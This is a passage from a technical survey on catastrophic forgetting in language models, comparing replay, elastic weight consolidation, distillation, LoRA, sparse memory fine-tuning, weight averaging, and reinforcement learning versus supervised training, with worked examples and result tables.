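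*SuRe* (2025) tested this simple method on sequences of language tasks, with one old example for every two new ones. The method consistently did better than elastic weight consolidation, a penalty method described below, and O-LoRA, which confines each task to its own directions in the weights. Storing the examples the model predicted least well improved the results further.

Other work changes when the model replays old examples. *When to Review* (2026) adapts an algorithm for scheduling flashcards, so that a model reviews examples it is likely to forget more often than ones it still handles well. *FOREVER* (2026) schedules replay by how much the model has changed rather than by the number of training steps. Its average score across tasks was 61.5%, compared with 58.7% for the strongest replay method it was tested against.

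Replay can also preserve outdated knowledge, such as what an error count meant under the old drive software, and more replay would make this problem worse.

*Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Sen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) trained small models to predict tool wear, tool breakage and anomalies in metal-cutting machines. The models forgot what they had learned if they replayed no old data, but replaying part of that data worked better than replaying all of it. The machines' conditions may have changed too much for some of the old readings to help, although three case studies cannot establish the reason.

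### How much old data is enough

For a short round of fine-tuning, very little old data may be enough to limit forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) ran 1,500 experiments with five sizes of language model, from 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and scientific papers, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Mixing in 1% of the original pre-training data prevented most forgetting and hardly affected learning of the new text.

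They measured forgetting by the loss on general text, which followed this formula closely:

loss after = loss before + A × Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of different new tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new text and decreases with model size. Replaying a share p has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Bp. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay is equivalent to using a model 6.4 times the size and cuts the middle term by about three-quarters.

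Longer training on less familiar data needs more replay of old data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued pre-training on hundreds of billions of new tokens. They used 5% replay when the new data were English text similar to the old, and 25% when the model had to learn German. Updated models with 405 million weights performed about as well on average as models trained from scratch on all the data, and took much less computation. A model with 10 billion weights also matched full retraining in the English case. Ibrahim and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 30% replay when it trained a model on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its programming.

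Replaying more old examples brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 6 billion weights trained on English, then French, then German. Its average retained loss was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. Going from 25% to 50% reduced the loss by less than a third as much as going from no replay to 25%.

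The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also affects how much replay a model needs. Pre-training usually ends with a very low rate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that they had to raise it again for the model to learn the new data well, but higher rates cause more forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that halving the rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed to reach the same loss. In the paper's experiments, replay allowed fast training at a high rate without much forgetting.

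Replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a very small model, with 6 million weights, on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strongly they protected its English. A model of the same design trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Companies train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, so these models may be harder to update than their size suggests.

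### Generated examples when the old data are gone

A company without access to a language model's training data can still use replay, because the model can generate text that resembles that data.

Marek and colleagues first tried this with a tiny model that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Ordinary training destroyed the model's accuracy on those tasks, while training with the generated examples preserved it completely.

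Another experiment used a model with 205 million weights, pre-trained on general text and then fine-tuned on mathematics. The model's own generated text protected its general knowledge as well as the real pre-training data did.

Chat models are less obviously suitable because their later training teaches them to answer requests rather than write documents. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, with no request, it produced the openings of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a computer program, much like its original training data.

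Generated text has weaknesses that stored examples lack. Rare knowledge gets little protection because the model seldom writes about it. The model may also reproduce parts of records that were deleted for privacy reasons. A disk model outputs only a probability of failure, so to use this method the operator would have to train a second model to generate realistic readings.

### Elastic weight consolidation

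An alternative is to store a description of which weights matter. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation. After training on scenario A, the developer records each weight wᵢ* and estimates its importance Fᵢ, which measures how sharply the loss on A rises when that weight alone changes. Training on B then minimises

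L(B) + (λ / 2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull the weights back to their old values, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

In the two-weight model, changing either weight has the same effect on the prediction for A, so both have an importance of 1. If the loss is half the squared error and λ is 1, training on B minimises

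½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The result is (0.25, 0.5), which predicts 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B. Both answers are wrong by 0.25. A stronger penalty reduces the error on A and increases the error on B by the same amount, so the two errors always add up to 0.5.

The method fails here because it treats each weight separately. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two weights, the true increase in the loss on A is

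½(d₁ + d₂)² = ½(d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + d₂²)

Moving to (0, 1) lowers w₁ by 0.5 and raises w₂ by 0.5. These changes cancel, so A's loss stays at zero. Elastic weight consolidation drops the middle term, 2d₁d₂, which accounts for changes in one weight offsetting changes in the other. It therefore adds a penalty of 0.25 for this harmless move.

The complete set of importances forms a matrix, but the method keeps only its diagonal. With the full matrix, the two-weight model reaches (0, 1), as it does with replay. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for large language models: near the old weights, replaying the original training data has approximately the same effect as a penalty with the full matrix.

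The full matrix is too big to use with large models because it has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. The diagonal method stores only two numbers per weight, the old value and the importance, which take up about 56 gigabytes for the same model at four bytes per number.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that protected all weights equally preserved performance on the first task much better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation allowed it to do both. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting and slightly slower learning of new tasks.

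In another of the 2016 experiments, a program alternated among ten Atari video games. Each game's score was capped at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. The program's total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but it learned to play several games with elastic weight consolidation. It also stored recent experience from each game and had a few weights specific to each, so the penalty was not its only protection against forgetting.

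The importances describe the loss only near the old weights, so they become less reliable as the weights change. Each further scenario adds more penalties for changing weights, and the overlap that Liu and colleagues found between tasks learned in sequence leaves fewer weights free for the next one. The importances also have to be measured before the old data are deleted. A company that never had those data can only estimate the importances from substitute data.

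### Distillation from the old model

Distillation penalises changes in the model's answers and leaves it free to change its weights in any way that preserves them. The developer keeps a copy of the old model and minimises

L(new) + λ × KL(old answers, new answers)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the old probability times the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. If the old model gave two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. The penalty is therefore above zero even though both models prefer the same answer.

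This method needs inputs on which to compare the two models, but not their correct answers, and the result depends heavily on which inputs are used. In the two-weight model, the old version predicts 1 for A's input. Training the new version to match this prediction while it learns B has the same effect as replay and leads to (0, 1). If the operator has only B's input, the old version predicts 0.5 there, but the correct answer is 0. If training counts both targets equally, it stops at (0.25, 0.5), the same point as the diagonal penalty.

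| Method in the two-weight model | Final weights | Prediction on A (correct: 1) | Prediction on B (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on B alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replay | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal penalty, strength 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Full-matrix penalty | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Distillation on A's input | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Distillation on B's input | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

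In 2016, Li and Hoiem proposed distillation on the new scenario's inputs, which they called Learning without Forgetting. The method suits cases where old and new inputs are similar and the old answers are still right. If the old inputs are unavailable, a language model can generate its own text for the distillation.

Marek and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary replay by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting with three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. Distillation prevented almost all the forgetting, whether it used text that the model had generated or another model's training data. Ordinary replay of the other model's data caused more forgetting than no protection.

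Thede and colleagues offer an explanation. A model's loss on its own training data is already near a minimum, so replaying those data mainly preserves its current behaviour. Its loss on another model's training data can still fall, so ordinary replay of those data also trains it on something new. The distillation loss is lowest when the updated model answers exactly as the old one did, whatever the text.

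Distillation requires more computing or storage, because the developer must either run the old model during training or save its probabilities for every possible token at every position. It also preserves the old model's mistakes, because it has no other source for the right answer. Most of the models that Marek and colleagues tested had fewer than 50 million weights and learned a single new task, so their results provide little evidence about long sequences of updates to large models.

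### Low-rank adapters

The most widely used way to confine an update is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model contains many large tables of weights, called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W = W₀ + γAB

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original. The adapter reduces 4,096 input numbers to 16 and then expands those to 4,096 outputs, so it can respond to only 16 combinations of the inputs.

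*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, the model trained on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The fully trained model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, compared with 22.4% for the model trained using LoRA with a high rank of 256. On three tests of common sense and science, the fully trained model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model scored 61.7%.

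The result was different for mathematics, where LoRA learned less than full training and preserved almost no more of the model's earlier abilities. After continued pre-training, the model scored 29.3% on school-level word problems with full training and 20.3% with LoRA, but it kept a score of 61% to 62% on the general tests with either method. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the mathematical text, which was mostly ordinary English, was closer to what the model already knew.

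LoRA did better in shorter training on questions and answers. At rank 256, it matched full training on programming, scoring 49.8% against 49.7%, while rank 16 reached 35.8% after four passes through the data. But for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rank 256 trains an eighth as many weights as full training, which gives up much of the saving. Full training changed the weights by amounts whose rank was 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings.

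Later studies disagree on whether LoRA reliably reduces forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had learned the new task equally well, so weaker learning does not fully explain the difference. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, it learned less and forgot more. LoRA limits an update to a few directions but does not limit its size, and a large change in one direction can still disturb many old answers.

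*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the title of the 2024 paper more closely. On a series of language tasks, full training forgot more than LoRA but still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. In a longer series of six tasks, LoRA's forgetting stayed near zero at first, then jumped when one particular task was introduced. When a single adapter learns every task, the tasks still share its weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduced forgetting by adding a diagonal penalty like the one used in elastic weight consolidation.

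A system with a separate adapter for each scenario again needs a way to choose among them. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with small low-rank edits to the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Similar tasks share an edit, and a distillation penalty protects the tasks already using it. The method identifies the task in use by averaging small classifiers' predictions over several prompts. It did better than strong LoRA-based alternatives on two series of tasks. However, it needs stored prompts from every earlier task, and averaging works only if successive prompts come from the same task, which is rarely true of requests to a public chatbot.

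### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Some language models include memory layers, which hold a large table of learned rows. The model reads only a few rows for each piece of text, so an update can change those and leave the others alone. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) narrows the update to rows that the model uses heavily for the new material but little for general text.

One way to find such rows comes from text search:

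score = share of new reads × log(reference batches / reference batches that use the row)

Suppose a row receives 2% of the reads from a new document and appears in one of 1,000 batches of general text. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,000), or about 0.14. Another row receives 5% of the reads but appears in 900 of the 1,000 batches, so its score is only about 0.005. The program updates the first row and protects the second, which probably holds widely used knowledge.

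The 2025 paper taught models new facts and then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions. For the same amount of new knowledge, the score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning.

Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

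Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) independently tested sparse memory fine-tuning in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory layers to a small Qwen model and trained it on medical exam questions. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of general ability stayed within about one point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning gained much more on the exam but lost more general ability. Sparse memory fine-tuning seems better suited to adding separate facts than to teaching a broad skill, which may require changing memory rows that the model uses for many kinds of text.

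### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also fine-tune a model freely and afterwards mix its weights with the old ones:

w = (1 − α) × w(old) + α × w(new)

Wortsman and colleagues applied this to image models in 2022 and called it WiSE-FT. It needs only a copy of the old weights and some tests for choosing α, with no old training data or further training.

In the two-weight model, an equal mix of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.5), again with an error of 0.25 on each scenario. No choice of α reaches (0, 1), because that point is not on the line between the old and new weights. Larger networks can fit both scenarios in many more ways, so averaging can work better there. It can also fail badly, as the straight-line tests in the pole-balancing experiment showed for two of the four algorithms.

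Thede and colleagues compared averaging with replay in language models that were learning German or legal text. Averaged models learned the new material well but forgot substantially more than models trained with replay.

CRAFT automatically sets the mix of old and new versions for its shared edits. The new version gets a weight of h / (h + k), where h is a constant and k is the KL divergence from the old version. This weight is one half when k equals h and one quarter when k is three times h.

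### Two recent methods against simple baselines

Many published methods outperform ordinary fine-tuning, but that is an easy baseline to beat. Better baselines are the original model, left unchanged, and plain replay with a sensible share of old data.

*Replay on Demand*, from September 2026, adjusts the share of replayed old examples during training instead of fixing it in advance. It scores each new example by how much worse the current model predicts it than a specialist trained only on the new material, and each old example by how much worse the model predicts it than before the update. The highest-scoring examples of either kind form the next training batch. Old examples start with a score of zero and enter the batches as the model begins to forget them. By the end of training, they made up 19% to 32% of the total.

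The table shows results for learning German. For the two larger models, a smaller model chose the examples.

| Model | Method | Loss on German | Rise in loss on general text | Fall on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No replay | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fixed 32% replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-30B | No replay | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
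| Nemotron-30B | Fixed 32% replay | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Nemotron-30B | Replay on Demand | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | No replay | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Fixed 32% replay | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Replay on Demand | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |

In all three cases, the model lost fewer points on the general tests with fixed replay than with Replay on Demand. It learned German slightly better with Replay on Demand, but the loss differed by at most 0.017. Both kinds of replay even improved the 35-billion-weight model's learning of German.

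The new method also requires more computing. It needs a specialist model, and in its standard form it must score two candidate examples for each one it trains on. Scoring an example is usually estimated to take a third as much computing as training on it, so this adds about two-thirds to the computing needed for an update. A smaller model can do the scoring with less computing.

With Replay on Demand, developers don't have to guess the right share of replay. When the 12-billion-weight Nemotron model was trained on the legal text, general loss rose by 0.125 with a fixed 10% share, compared with 0.071 with Replay on Demand at the same level of learning. But a few short trials with different fixed shares may be enough to avoid a poor choice, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between shares appear very early in training.

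A method from October 2026 beat ordinary fine-tuning but scored below the original model with no update. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) added a description of a general procedure to each training example, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify", hoping that a model would connect new problems to skills it already had. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on four branches of mathematics in turn. Its final average was 25.1%, compared with 20.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.3% for the original model.

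The update also damaged a related skill. On a separate set of school-level word problems, the original model scored 63.0%, the model trained with the new method scored 39.2%, and the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.6%. The new method prevented much of the harm, but the update was still not worth making.

It was more useful where the model had more to learn. A Llama model of the same size improved from 8.7% to 22.8% on the mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 20.3%. On three agent tasks, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's score from 38.8% to 78.8% with the added procedures and to 73.0% without them.

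### Choosing a method

Methods that store more information about the past have an advantage in tests. *From Weights to Features* (2026) therefore compares methods only within three groups: those that keep nothing from earlier tasks, those that keep the network's internal activity, and those that keep 2% to 10% of the old examples. Developers face the same limits on what they can store, and the table arranges the main methods by what they keep.

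| Method | Old data needed | Extra memory | After many updates | Must the scenario be known at prediction time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A stored sample | The stored examples | Works if the sample stays representative and valid | No |
| Distillation on generated text | None | A copy of the old model during training | Errors may pass from each version to the next | No |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Once, to measure importance | Two numbers per weight | The weights become harder to change | No |
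| One adapter per scenario | None | Under 1% of the adapted weights at low rank | The number of adapters grows | Yes, or a router must infer it |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | General text, to see which rows it uses | Memory layers | Little evidence so far | No |
| Averaging weights | Test examples only | A copy of the old weights | Small losses may add up | No |

Replay and penalties do not slow down predictions, but Chen and colleagues note that added modules do, slightly. With LoRA, a developer can remove the delay by permanently adding AB to the original matrix, but switching between adapters then becomes harder.

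For the disk operator, replay is the best starting point if full retraining is too slow, because the records are small and the operator can discard those from before the software change. A company that adapts one language model for many business customers knows who is sending each request, so it can give each customer a separate adapter and delete it when the contract ends. If the company wants to teach the shared model a new programming language but lacks the original training data, distillation on generated text has the strongest support, although most of the evidence comes from small models.

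## Training on the model's own outputs and on live feedback

Forgetting also depends on where the new training answers come from, which replay, penalties and adapters don't change. To make a chatbot better at chemistry, a company can train it on solutions from experts or from another model. It can also have the chatbot write its own solutions and train it to make the correct ones more likely. Both approaches can reach the same accuracy in chemistry, but training on the chatbot's own solutions usually does less damage to its other skills.

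### Two training losses

Supervised fine-tuning minimises

L(supervised) = −E[log π(y | x)], where y comes from the supplied answers

Reinforcement learning, in a basic form, minimises

L(reinforcement) = −E[A(x, y) × log π(y | x)], where y comes from the model itself

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and E is the average over the training data. A is the advantage, which is an answer's score minus the average score of the model's answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question five times, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If four answers are correct, the average score is 0.8, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.2 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.8. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely.

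On-policy data are answers generated by the current version of the model. Training on them tends to keep the model close to its existing behavior. For example, a model might be able to solve a problem correctly with either algebra or a diagram, but currently get 20% of its attempts wrong.

| Model | Algebra (%) | Diagram (%) | Wrong (%) | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
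| Trained on its own correct answers | 73.5 | 24.5 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Trained on an expert's answers, all with diagrams | 1 | 97 | 2 | 2.60 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time. The model trained on its own answers still uses algebra for three-quarters of its solutions, while the model trained on the expert's solutions has almost stopped using it, even though algebra wasn't causing the errors. If the expert had used algebra for three-quarters of the solutions, supervised training could have produced the same model as training on its own answers.

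### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can in a simulation. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised answers came from larger language models, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct result.

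They measured forgetting in the language model with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. For the robot, they tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results for each method, as in the earlier work on forgetting frontiers. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised training. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss on the old tasks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with supervision kept some old ability at first but lost it quickly as accuracy on the new task neared its peak.

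The trade-off also appeared in larger models. When the researchers repeated the supervised chemistry training on models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the models started with better general abilities but could still reach high accuracy only by losing a lot of them.

A change in answer format can lower benchmark scores, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared each trained model's internal patterns with the original model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, where 1 means no difference.

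### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, the researchers needed an experiment that used little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

In the digit task, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even input, and any odd digit for an odd one, so labelling an 8 as a 2 counted as correct. One supervised version trained the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, so the network could keep giving the correct answers it was already most likely to give.

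Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence between the original and trained networks, measured on the digits. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Other measures did worse on the digit task, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 for the size of the weight changes and at most 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activity.

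This measure is convenient because it requires no data from old tasks. A developer can calculate it during training with only the new questions and a copy of the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the KL divergence mattered more than the training method. For each digit, they calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the original network's preferences. In the example above, this would be 75% algebra and 25% diagrams. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched the results of reinforcement learning itself.

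The oracle experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the answers while keeping the supervised loss. However, they could calculate the ideal labels only because the network had ten possible answers. Nobody can list every correct answer to a question put to a language model. The paper also does not explain why changing a model's behaviour on the new task harms its performance on old ones.

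Another experiment, on the chemistry task, tested whether learning from wrong answers explained reinforcement learning's advantage. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting with or without wrong answers. Training on answers from other models caused much more forgetting, even when it included wrong answers to avoid. Forgetting therefore depended more on where the answers came from than on whether training included wrong ones.

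The researchers also examined a claim that reinforcement learning protects old skills by changing only a few weights. They traced this pattern to the usual number format for training, which rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the pattern disappeared while performance stayed the same.

### Mode-seeking and *Retaining by Doing*

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar result with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. The answers for supervised training came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same question. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety.

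The table shows changes in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved.

| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
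| Qwen 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training improved the models' instruction following more than GRPO did, but GRPO caused far less forgetting in every case. On a test of ordinary conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before this training. It fell to zero with supervised training on arithmetic puzzles but was 42.0% with GRPO. Some of the drop to zero may be spurious forgetting, since a model that treated every request as a puzzle would also lose every comparison.

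Chen and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. Supervised training minimises KL(target, model), which is large if the model rarely gives an answer that is common in the target. The model therefore has to spread its probability over all the target's answers. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model, target), which is large if the model often gives answers that are rare in the target. The model can then concentrate on one group of good answers and neglect another, a behaviour called mode-seeking.

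Mode-seeking seems likely to make forgetting worse, because the model could abandon its old behaviour altogether. In a simulation to test this, the target had two peaks, one for old behaviour and one for new. When the model had only one peak, which had to move or stretch to cover the new behaviour, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised training. To gain 0.9 of the overlap with the new peak, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old one, while supervised training lost 0.64.

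The result reversed when the model had two peaks, one of them near the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak to the new behaviour and left the old peak largely intact, while supervised training took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peak model because they already have many kinds of behaviour. But when the second peak started further from its target, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

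### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting. *RL's Razor* used no explicit KL penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing theirs made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also found that models usually learned less with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, than with GRPO, but forgot about as little in most cases.

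The studies differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. For example, a Llama model with 1 billion weights lost 28.9 points after one kind of supervised training and 34.6 after another, although the first produced a higher KL divergence. But they pooled results from three very different tasks. The KL divergence after supervised training was between 3 and 61 on two of them and above 790 on the third, so one straight line was unlikely to fit them all. In every comparison in their table, GRPO had both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting.

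The second kind of supervised training, which caused the larger loss, used the model's own answers. The researchers generated up to five correct answers per question before training and trained on them twice. In theory this should have been safe, because *RL's Razor* proves that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the set of correct answers closest to its original output. The damage probably occurred because a few fixed answers are a poor sample of everything the model could have written, and the model can memorise their exact wording.

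When models trained on new answers they generated at the start of each pass through the questions, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training with little or no forgetting. This is a useful compromise because it generates answers less often than full reinforcement learning, which needs new ones for every update.

### Later tests and counterexamples

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) adds theoretical support for the idea that even training on correct answers can cause forgetting. It analyses a very simple model that gives one-word answers. Supervised training also taught the model to prefer some equally correct answers over others, which could shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning treated the correct answers alike, provided the model started with no preference among them.

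Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove several results about the two-peak case. Let β be the probability that a model gives to its old behaviour. If old and new behaviour do not overlap and the model already has the new behaviour right, the supervised loss on new data is

log(1 / (1 − β))

At β = 0.75 the loss is 1.39, and it reaches zero only when the old behaviour has disappeared. Replaying a share λ of old data moves the best value of β to λ. Reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour in their analysis, but they give it a target that explicitly includes that behaviour, which in practice comes from a KL penalty. The analysis therefore cannot fully explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little forgetting without that penalty.

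Reinforcement learning causes substantial forgetting in some tests. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models that read both text and images and trained them on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets from 2025 because some earlier studies had used data released years before their models, which the models might already have seen in pre-training.

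The table shows average accuracy in per cent for a model with 4 billion weights. GSPO is a newer alternative to GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method.

| Method | Each task just after training on it | All five tasks at the end | General benchmarks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

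The original model scored 59.5% on the general benchmarks. GRPO and GSPO preserved more of the model's existing knowledge than supervised training did, but the model still lost 6 to 9 points on these benchmarks and much of what it had just learned.

Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to limit. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

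B × √(H × K / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and K is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, K would have to be 0.00002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points. But the formula shows why a measurement on new questions can mislead: the model may behave much as before on those questions and very differently on old ones. *RL's Razor* may have found a close relationship partly because it studied one new task at a time.

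CPO resembles elastic weight consolidation but uses a measure of importance that takes less computation. It protects the weights that changed most during earlier tasks by penalising further changes to them. Protecting randomly chosen weights instead reduced final accuracy from 67.3% to 56.2%, barely above GSPO alone.

However, reinforcement learning does not always cause noticeable forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction following in several models after further reinforcement learning, though a long series of unfamiliar tasks is a harder test than one round of training.

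### Self-distillation when there is no reward

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers. A company may have only examples of good work, such as letters written by its staff, and no program that can grade a new letter. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training:

1. The model reads a question and writes its own answer. In this role it is the student.
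2. A second copy, the teacher, reads the same question together with an expert's example.
3. For each token of the student's answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and teacher give to every possible next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

The loss is KL(student, teacher), averaged over the student's own answers. The method works only if the model can learn from an example in its context. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them when shown the matching example. With the example in context, its answers also stayed closer to its original behaviour than those of a model trained directly on the examples (a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

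Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions in turn. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when they used self-distillation, but when they used supervised training, its performance on each skill fell as soon as it began learning the next.

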